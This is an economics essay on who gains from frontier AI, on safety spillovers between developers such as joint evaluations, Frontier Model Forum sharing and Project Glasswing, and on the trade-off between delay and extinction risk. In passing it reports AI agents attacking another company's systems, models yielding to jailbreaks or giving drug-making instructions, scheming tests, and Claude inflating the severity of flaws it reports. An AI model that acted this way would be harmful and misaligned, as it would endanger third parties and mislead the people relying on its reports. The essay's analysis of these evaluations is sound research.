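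The comparison with revenue is also out of date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their surplus estimate with $14.2 billion of revenue and conclude that users capture most of the gains. That figure is a forecast of worldwide revenue for 2025 by the research company Gartner. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn almost twice as much in a single quarter, so the gap has narrowed a lot since 2025.

But most of that new money comes from businesses. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI's president says business customers account for more than half of its revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The surveys measure what AI is worth to individuals, nearly half of whom use it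 at work, but not what their employers gain. Dividing American users' surplus by worldwide business revenue therefore does not show what share of the value any group receives.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales it makes through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference in accounting explains part of Anthropic's lead.

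A company's market value reflects what investors think all its future profits are worth today, so it is easily misused as a measure of what the company earns now. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. That was around 200 times its adjusted profit, which is about $10 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate. Investors expect Anthropic to keep far more of AI's value in future than it does now, and they may be wrong.

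### Chip makers and cloud companies

About half of what customers pay Anthropic goes to the companies that supply its computing power. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in revenue on computing, or 48%, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). At the end of 2025, it was still spending more on computing than it brought in.

Cloud companies do not keep all of this as profit, because they have to buy the equipment. Tully puts chips and other gear at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. In the year to January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia made a net profit of about $73 billion on revenue of $130 billion, mostly from selling chips for AI data centres. OpenAI has never made a comparable profit, so a study of developers' profits alone would miss the largest profits the industry has produced so far.

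Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money by renting computing power to Anthropic and from sales through their online marketplaces, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. They also sell AI that competes with Claude. If Anthropic lost sales, Google might gain a customer for Gemini but lose one for its data centres.

Developers have promised these suppliers large sums. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had committed about $665 billion to cloud companies, running to 2030. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Tully examined $630 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts, and 70% of that, roughly $441 billion, cannot be canceled and is owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A slowdown would therefore affect developers and suppliers very differently. If it reduced Anthropic's sales, the company would still owe this money,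 and its suppliers would be protected until the contracts ran out, as long as Anthropic could pay.

These contracts also limit how much developers would save by slowing down together. They could save on researchers' salaries quite quickly, but they would still have to pay for computing they have already promised to buy. They could use that computing to serve more customers.

### What keeps prices down

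The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold.

Users' bills have not fallen nearly as much, because most people move to the newest model instead of staying with one from 2022, and businesses give it longer tasks that use more tokens. A subscriber who has paid $20 a month throughout has gained through better quality. Prices for current models are also under pressure. Dina attributes part of OpenAI's recent growth to aggressive price cuts, and Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts had cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. If customers had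 used just as much without those reductions, its third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher.

Competition between a few developers is one cause. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Most users can switch between these providers or use several at once. People in the Stanford survey used an average of 2.6 AI products, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

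Open-weight models also limit prices, since any company with enough computing power can run them and sell access. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities, found that the lag has averaged four months since January. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

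Suppose only one closed model can check a company's contracts reliably, and the company would pay $10,000 a month for that. The developer can charge close to $10,000. About three months later, an open-weight model does the same work for $3,000 a month, and the developer can no longer charge much more than that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests such savings are realistic. In September, the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a broad index.

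In Nordhaus's terms, the extra profit from a new ability shrinks by much more than a fifth each year. If it halved every three months, the inventor in the earlier example would earn about $3.50 in total instead of $35. Developers keep earning extra profit by releasing new models. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and people keep paying for them while open models catch up on the older tasks.

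Open-weight models would still protect users if the closed developers agreed to slow down together, because rivals outside the agreement, such as Kimi's developer, would catch up sooner. An agreement or law that also covered open-weight models would remove this protection, although it might be necessary for safety.

### What could raise prices

Computing has become more expensive for developers that need it quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss largely because it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing. Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts, and it expects to switch to cheaper capacity over time. If chips stay scarce, developers may have to pass the cost on to customers, and open-weight models may also cost more to use because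 they need the same chips.

Developers can also capture more value without raising prices. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it expected them to bring in about $1 billion a year. Free users still pay nothing, but the adverts make the product slightly worse, which reduces their surplus.

Switching may become harder as people rely on AI more. A chatbot that has stored years of someone's preferences is harder to leave than one that starts afresh each time. A company that has built its software around one model may have to retest it all before moving to another. Developers could then raise prices for existing customers while still offering low prices to new ones. The number of competing developers could also fall if a large one ran out of money. OpenAI, for example, spends about $2.09 for every dollar it takes in.

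### The cost to young workers

When an employer buys AI instead of hiring a graduate, the graduate has no part in the sale. If the job would have paid $60,000 a year and the AI costs $10,000, the employer saves $50,000 and the graduate may have to take a job that pays much less. Much of this is a transfer from the graduate to the employer, so it changes who gains from AI more than it changes the total gain. But time out of work is a net loss, and surveys of AI users do not capture it.

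Whether AI has already reduced hiring is unclear. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. But a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh found that hiring conditions for these entry-level jobs had started to weaken in early 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so it cannot have started the decline, though it may have made it worse. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back on hiring.

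If AI caused part of the fall, a slower pace would give young people longer to train for other work. That would be a public gain from coordination even if no AI accident happened. Employers would lose something, as would customers who would otherwise have paid lower prices.

### How much users could lose and developers could share

American users would lose the $183 billion only if AI vanished. An agreement between developers to slow down would put only future improvements at risk. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose by $26.50 a month. If a slower pace had halved that rise, each user would have been $13.25 a month worse off, or about $18 billion a year across 115 million users. This estimate is generous because part of the rise probably came from people finding better uses for the same models, and the value per user then fell slightly without any slowdown. Still,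 the loss is large enough to take the subscribers' complaint seriously.

A modest price rise would cost users much less. About a quarter of the people in the March survey had a paid subscription, which suggests some 29 million subscribers among Americans. An extra $5 a month would cost them about $1.8 billion a year in total. The other three quarters would suffer mainly from slower improvement, worse free plans or more adverts.

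For anyone who thinks all three groups can gain, these figures favour lighter forms of coordination. Sharing information about jailbreaks puts almost none of the users' surplus at risk. A joint limit on the pace of development risks more of it, and also appeals to developers for reasons unrelated to safety. If OpenAI could have cut its research budget by a quarter without falling behind, it would have saved more than $2 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its operating loss for those months was $9.3 billion, so it would have lost money even if it had done no research.

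AI developers have very little profit yet, which is a problem for people who want them to share their gains. A tax on profits would collect nothing from OpenAI. Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $10 billion a year is roughly a twelfth of the level at which payments under the Windfall Clause begin. For now, the wealth is in developers' shares and chip makers' profits. A 5% public stake in Anthropic would briefly have been worth about $100 billion on the first day of trading, although the company had made an operating loss in its latest reported quarter.

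## Whether one developer's safety work benefits rivals and outsiders

A developer pays to make its models safer, but much of the benefit may go to others. Rivals can reuse what it learned. The whole industry avoids the suspicion that would follow an accident. People who are not the developer's customers are also less likely to get hurt, just as better car brakes protect pedestrians. A developer that cannot charge for these benefits may do too little safety work on its own.

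### Knowledge, reputation and protection

When a developer publishes a safety method, its rivals avoid most of the work of finding it, though they still have to adapt it to their own models. The rivals' users get a more trustworthy chatbot without switching provider. If the developer keeps the method secret, most of the benefit stays with its own customers, although researchers who change jobs take some knowledge with them.

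An accident at one developer also hurts the reputation of the others, much as one reactor accident hurts every nuclear operator. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for limits on all the leading developers, including his own company. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion and, through stricter rules and lost customers, cost each of three rivals $2 billion. A safety programme that halves the chance is worth $500 million to the developer and $300 million to its rivals combined. If the programme costs $600 million, the developer will not pay for it alone, even though the industry would gain $200 million overall.

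An accident can also benefit rivals. If frightened customers switched to them and brought each $3 billion in profit, each rival would end up $1 billion better off. Askell and colleagues mention evidence that the link between safety failures and reputation is more complicated than it looks. A shared reputation probably matters most when an accident is bad enough for governments to restrict every company. It also benefits the public less than it might, because companies can protect it by hiding accidents as well as by preventing them.

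When a developer stops its model from helping with biological weapons, it pays for the safeguards, and some users lose out when the model refuses a legitimate question about biology. The people it protects are mostly not customers, and how well it protects them depends on what other developers do. If four models could help an attacker equally well and three refuse, the attacker will use the fourth, and the other three companies' safeguards will have achieved very little. By contrast, a developer that prevents accidents, such as its own agents breaking into other people's computers, removes one source of damage whatever its rivals do. Protection against misuse therefore depends much more than accident prevention does on safeguards spreading to every capable model, including open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

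### A model of rivals who coordinate their research

The standard economic model of this problem comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). They examined whether competitors do more or less research when they coordinate it but still compete for customers.

In the model, two companies sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making the product. When one company cuts its own cost by $1 a unit, its rival's cost also falls by β dollars a unit, without the rival paying for it. The rival gets no reduction if β is 0 and the full $1 if β is 1.

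Each further saving is harder to find, so cutting the cost of a unit by *x* costs a company γx²/2. If γ is 4, a saving of $1 a unit costs $2 of research and a saving of $2 costs $8. M is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of a unit before any research. If the price falls by $1 for each extra unit on the market, each company's research is

x = M(2−β) / [4.5γ − (2−β)(1+β)]

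when the companies act separately, and

x = M(1+β) / [4.5γ − (1+β)²]

when they choose their research together to maximise their joint profit.

With M = 10, γ = 4 and a spillover of β = 0.8, a company acting separately does 12/15.84, or about 0.76, of research (x). If the companies coordinate, each does 18/14.76, or about 1.22. The extra research makes each unit cheaper to produce, so total output, which is two thirds of M + (1+β)x, rises from 7.58 to 8.13 units. Because demand is linear, consumer surplus is half the square of output, and it rises from 28.7 to 33.0. The table compares these results with those for a spillover of 0.2. Joint profit is what the two companies have left after paying for their research.

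| β | What the companies coordinate | Research per company | Total output | Consumer surplus | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nothing | 1.14 | 7.58 | 28.7 | 23.5 |
| 0.2 | Research | 0.72 | 7.25 | 26.3 | 24.2 |
| 0.2 | Research and output | 0.82 | 5.49 | 15.1 | 27.5 |
| 0.8 | Nothing | 0.76 | 7.58 | 28.7 | 26.4 |
| 0.8 | Research | 1.22 | 8.13 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| 0.8 | Research and output | 1.41 | 6.27 | 19.7 | 31.3 |

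Coordinating research helps users when β is 0.8 and hurts them when it is 0.2. The companies gain about the same in both cases (0.7 and 0.6), so they would have about as much reason to coordinate when it hurts users.

The turning point for β is 0.5 because at that value one company's research leaves the other's sales unchanged. Suppose the first company cuts its cost by $1 a unit. The second company's cost falls by β dollars, which leads it to produce 2β/3 more units, but it also faces a stronger competitor, which leads it to produce 1/3 of a unit less. The net change is (2β−1)/3, or 0.2 units more when β is 0.8 and 0.2 units less when β is 0.2. A company acting alone ignores this effect on its rival, but companies that maximise their joint profit take it into account, so they do more research if it helps the other company and less if it hurts.

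If the companies also coordinate output, they behave like a monopoly. They do more research than when they coordinate research alone, because they keep more of the value it creates, but they produce less to keep the price up. With β at 0.8, their product costs less to make than under either of the other two arrangements, yet consumer surplus is only 19.7, far less than if they had never cooperated. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin point out that American and European antitrust rules already allowed joint research.

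Even when companies coordinate, they do less research than would be best for society. When β is 0.8, the best level is about 3.8 per company, roughly three times what the coordinating companies do.

### How sharing changes the result

In an erratum that corrected their ranking for small spillovers, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) discuss what makes the spillover β large. Basic research spills over more than work on a specific product, and results are easier to copy when products are standardised. An agreement between companies can also raise β, to as much as 1 if they run a joint laboratory and communicate perfectly.

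Suppose β starts at 0.2 and the two companies agree on how much research each will do. If they keep their results to themselves, consumer surplus falls from 28.7 to 26.3. If they also share everything they find, β becomes 1 and consumer surplus rises to 36.7. So an agreement to exchange results can benefit users even when little would have leaked without it. A joint slowdown in which AI developers limit research and share nothing looks much more like the first case.

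Safety research does not fit the model very well. Customers notice a lower price but cannot easily judge safety, so a developer may have little reason to do safety work even if the spillover is small.

The model leaves out people who are not customers. The fall in research from 1.14 to 0.72 could be worse for them than for users. A similar fall could happen in AI if safety is a selling point and developers do extra work to look safer than each other. An agreement on how much testing is enough would let them all do less of this work.

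In the model, a company is hurt when its rival improves, unless enough of the improvement spills over to it. But AI developers share a reputation, so one may benefit from a rival's safety work even if it learns nothing from it, because an accident at the rival could bring restrictions on both. If so, coordination would increase safety research even when spillovers are below 0.5.

The model also has only two companies, a single round and research that always succeeds. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial". The model is more useful for identifying which agreements to worry about than for predicting how large the gains would be.

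### Measured spillovers from research

The benefit firms get from each other's research is hard to measure because the same research can help one firm and hurt another. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects using data on American firms. It compared firms' patents to see who worked on similar technology, and their sales to see who competed for the same customers. For example, a carmaker and a phone maker may both patent batteries, so they can learn from each other without taking each other's customers.

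Bloom and colleagues found that the benefit from shared knowledge was larger than the harm from lost customers. Overall, research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives to check that the research caused these effects.

In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) used data on 1,985 firms up to 2015 to estimate that extra research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm doing it. The ratio of the social return to the firm's return had risen from about three in the 1980s to about four.

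Both studies average across all kinds of research, and neither looks at safety research separately. They measure outcomes such as sales, patents and market value, so they would not count the benefit to a passer-by who was spared an accident. One of the estimates also depends on the method. When Lucking and colleagues used tax credits to isolate cause and effect, the link between other firms' research and a firm's market value shrank by two thirds, though the harm from competitors' research hardly changed.

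AI developers use very similar technology and sell to the same customers, so both effects are probably strong for them. If customers choose mainly on capability, the harm from lost customers should be weaker for safety research than for research that makes a model more capable. The gap between what society gains and what the developer gains could then be even wider than average, though nobody has measured it.

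### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards so that the tests would work, and they published the results in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to make models invent facts, which avoided some errors but made them less useful. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in turn and found o3 the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more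 willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Each company paid for its own testing and received a free examination from a competitor that looked for different things. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing. Anthropic made a similar point in remarks quoted by VentureBeat, saying that no single team could explore every useful way to test a model. Knowledge of how to test models is worth more when companies pool it.

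It is less clear how much safer the exercise made the models. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found were generally ones OpenAI was already working on. It also reported improvements in GPT-5, but it had released that model before the results came out and attributed part of the improvement to its own training methods. So the exercise may have confirmed OpenAI's priorities more than it changed them.

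Users could learn something from the published results, since they normally have to rely on what a developer reports about its own models. But OpenAI warned against treating the results as a fair comparison, because each company knew its own models better and had written some of the tests to attack those models. The tests were also deliberately extreme, so a high failure rate does not mean a model often fails in normal use. People who had never used either chatbot gained only if the companies fixed something as a result.

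Other developers could read the reports for free, but the reports did not give them the tests themselves. Anthropic went further with Petri, an auditing tool that it lists on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Petri uses AI agents to build test situations for other models. Because it is open source, a small developer or a university can run it without Anthropic's permission.

### Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

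The Frontier Model Forum keeps confidential any information its members share. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participating companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If Microsoft discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, it can warn the other five before attackers use it. In terms of the 1988 model, the agreement raises β between the members and leaves each free to decide how much research to do.

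The members pay for the research and learn what the others have found. Their users should get models that are harder to manipulate, and the public is safer if fewer attackers get help. The Forum reports that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but does not describe any of them. Outsiders can't tell how many weaknesses members fixed, how serious they were, or whether one company supplied most of the information.

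Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Companies may also share more if they can do it privately. A commenter argued in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that lawyers and press officers would more readily approve sharing research with other labs than publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or falling behind competitors.

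Developers outside the Forum do not get the information, and neither do their users. The six do not include SpaceXAI or the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. This weakens the protection for everyone else, because an attacker can use one of these companies' models instead. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading developers, and wants to offer safety tools more widely.

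Companies can also use a channel like this to protect their business. According to the web article *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which cites a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who train models on the outputs of the three companies' models. The three companies gain from stopping this. The public may also gain if the copied models lack safeguards, but users could lose because cheap Chinese models help keep prices down.

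### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic gives partner organisations access to its Mythos model so they can check their own code, and it also scans open-source software itself. The project is mainly one developer's work and involves no agreement about how fast to build AI, so it is a useful test of how far a developer's safety work helps others without such an agreement.

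Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 量子位. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it can charge customers more than it spends to serve them. The partners include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI models that compete with Claude.

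Anthropic reports large benefits for some partners. In an early update, it wrote that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. It also said that Mythos helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic had an interest in choosing impressive examples, and these do not show how many of the flaws were dangerous. Still, anyone who uses the patched software is safer, whether or not they use Claude.

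The results for open-source software are easier to check, because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and, after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers (the people who look after each program), and 193 not yet reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

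Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws on its disclosure dashboard, about 12% of the 5,087 it had reported in 680 projects. VulnCheck puts the share at about 4%. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that Anthropic includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only the ledger entries marked "fixed". Both counts leave out part of the benefit because they exclude flaws that companies like Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own software.

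Reporting a flaw protects people only once someone writes a patch and users install it, and much of that work falls on outsiders. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, far more than its staff and contractors could check. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. But Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, usually without an independent check. Some maintainers had asked for these.

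Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports, and curl had published 34 of them by early November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 19 of those 34 as not security flaws, six as low severity and nine as still waiting for a decision. If a maintainer needs two hours to check a report, checking all 5,087 reports would take about 10,000 hours, before anyone starts writing a fix. At $100 an hour, that labour would be worth about $1 million, and volunteers would do much of it.

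Claude also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' own. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Exaggerated ratings waste effort by making it harder to tell which reports are urgent.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reads the numbers more harshly than it needs to. It points out, for example, that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic. But that figure doesn't show whether the flaws were never very useful to attackers or whether people repaired them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

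Anthropic also benefits, because much of its own infrastructure runs on the software it scans, and partners who try Mythos may become paying customers. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic released too little detail for others to check its claims. Good publicity gives Anthropic a reason to pay for work that mostly helps other people, but it comes much sooner from announcing thousands of flaws than from helping a volunteer fix one.

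Since October, Anthropic has offered open-source projects free, opt-in vulnerability scans. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it admitted that its capacity to check findings was still the bottleneck. Paying people to check and repair flaws would probably help outsiders more than finding another 10,000. Developers could share that cost, since they all depend on open-source software. They could also combine their lists so that maintainers do not receive reports of the same flaw from several companies.

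### Do developers free-ride on each other's safety work?

If a developer expects its rivals to publish their safety research, it can save money by waiting for it. The same thing happens in the 1988 model. With the numbers used earlier and no coordination, each company does 1.25 units of research if none of it leaks to its rival, but only 0.625 if all of it does, because the rival then benefits too.

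Users are no worse off when the companies copy each other's research. Each company gets its own 0.625 and its rival's 0.625, so the cost of a unit falls by 1.25, the same as without copying, and consumer surplus is still 28.1. The companies just spend less on research. Users would have gained more if the companies had shared their results and agreed to do more research, which would have raised consumer surplus to 36.7. The exact balance depends on the model's assumptions, but copying makes up for at least some of the research that companies stop doing.

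In practice, companies do not seem to do less research when others do more. Lucking and colleagues found that when the research of firms with similar technology was 10% higher, a firm's own research spending relative to its sales was about 12.5% higher. This may partly reflect new opportunities that attract all the firms at once, so it doesn't prove that one firm's research causes another's. But it makes widespread free-riding seem less likely, at least for research in general.

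Companies need their own experts to make use of other people's results. A developer without a safety team would struggle to apply a new method for detecting deception, or even to judge whether it worked. Free-riding may still be a bigger problem for safety research than for other research, because a developer quickly loses customers when it falls behind on capability but may not notice that it has fallen behind on safety until something goes wrong.

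Developers can limit free-riding by sharing only with those who share in return, as the Forum's members do in principle. But this keeps safety knowledge from the companies that may need it most. If a small developer's model helps with a cyberattack, the victims are harmed whether or not that developer shared any research. It makes more sense to give away knowledge that protects against misuse and fund it another way, such as through a levy on the largest developers or public funding. Developers could still keep commercially valuable research private.

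### When safety research also speeds up capabilities

Some safety research makes models more capable, or makes a risky product reliable enough to sell. In the cross-evaluation, OpenAI pointed to reasoning as an example. Its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, generally did best on the safety tests, although Claude Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's tests for scheming when reasoning was switched on. Reasoning also makes models better at difficult tasks, so a rival that adopts such a method for safety will get a more powerful model as well.

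Glasswing has a similar problem, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic tries to deal with this by controlling who gets access. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme into a three-tier system, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Controlling access reduces the danger for now, but it also means that one company decides which defenders get the best tools.

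The Frontier Model Forum allows members to use shared information only for safety and security, in areas such as testing, safeguards and incident response. That should prevent the most obvious abuse, such as using a rival's test data to train a model to be better at hacking. It is harder to stop engineers from learning something that helps them in other work. They also learn that a dangerous new ability is possible when they hear that a competitor's model has it. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know how the Forum would enforce the limits.

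When safety research both reduces risk and brings the next model sooner, whether the public gains depends on the size of each effect. Suppose today's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and its successor would have a 2% chance. A new safety method cuts both risks by 30%, to 0.7% and 1.4%. If the method also brings the successor forward by three months, the coming year has nine months at the lower rate and three at the higher one. The risk for the year is then about 0.9%, slightly below the 1% it would have been without the method. The two effects cancel out if the successor arrives about five months early. If it arrives a whole year early, the risk is 1.4%, and the public is less safe for that year.

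Users may see it differently, since they get the better model sooner. The public would benefit most if the method were used on both models without releasing the successor sooner. A limit on pace could achieve that, as long as developers kept sharing their safety research while the limit was in force.

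## Whether the public's gain in safety outweighs the cost of delay

A slower pace of AI development makes people wait for something valuable, and in return it may make a disaster less likely. Four numbers decide whether that is a good trade: the length of the delay in years (T), the cost of each year of waiting (S), the size of the disaster (H), and the amount by which the delay cuts its probability (Δp). Waiting costs T × S and avoids Δp × H of expected harm, so it pays when

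Δp > T·S / H.

Suppose delay costs $500 billion a year, and the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. A half-year delay would cost $250 billion, which is 0.25% of $100 trillion, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 2% to 1.5% would reduce the expected damage by $500 billion, twice the cost of the delay. Cutting it from 2% to 1.9% would reduce the expected damage by only $100 billion, so the delay would not be worthwhile.

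By the earlier estimate, halving the pace of improvement would cost American users about $18 billion a year, so $500 billion is more than enough to also cover losses to developers, businesses and other countries. But the $500 billion excludes major medical advances, and the $100 trillion excludes human extinction. Including either can change the answer completely.

### Medicine and extinction

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. According to Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. If better AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, and each life counts as $1 million, S rises by $620 billion to $1.12 trillion. To break even, a half-year delay then has to cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.56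 percentage points.

If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, H is $8,000 trillion at the same value per life. The delay then has to cut the probability of disaster by only 0.007 percentage points, or about 1 in 14,000, even without counting people not yet born.

In the most hopeful case for medicine, AI would prevent all 62 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by half a year would then lose 31 million lives, or 0.39% of humanity. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.39 percentage points. The value placed on a life hardly affects this threshold, because the harm and the benefit of delay are both counted in lives.

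### How much risk is worth taking for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption (10% divided by 1%). Jones values a year of life for the average American today at $250,000, about 6 times annual consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this ratio rises. In the model, they should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

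How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call log utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, with a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. At a 2% annual risk, the limit is 5 instead of 10. Because 5 is already below 6, they should not start in either case.

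Jones also considers an AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | Near-log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

If people's coefficient of risk aversion is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of death, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a person's life. Longer lives justify far more risk, because someone who fears death also values a lower chance of dying from cancer.

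These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it, so they are little help in deciding how fast to proceed. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk falls. His equations imply that with a risk aversion of 2 and no medical benefit, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the one-off risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the risk must fall by about 0.6 points. A society willing to accept a 4.9% risk rather than go without AI forever should still wait a year to bring the risk down to 4%.

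Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of optimal pauses. The corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases where the original table did not show this.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) set a much stricter limit than Jones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that society should accept an immediate one-off risk only if it is below 0.28%, even if AI raised growth to 30% a year. They assume a risk aversion of 1.5, at which Jones's model would allow a risk of more than 4.9%. Reasonable models differ so widely that neither limit is precise enough to write into a rule.

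### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Delaying AI is one way to give up income in exchange for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates how much it could be worth giving up. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was about 0.3%.

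How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures count only people alive today. Counting one future generation of the same size raises the best amount in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of output.

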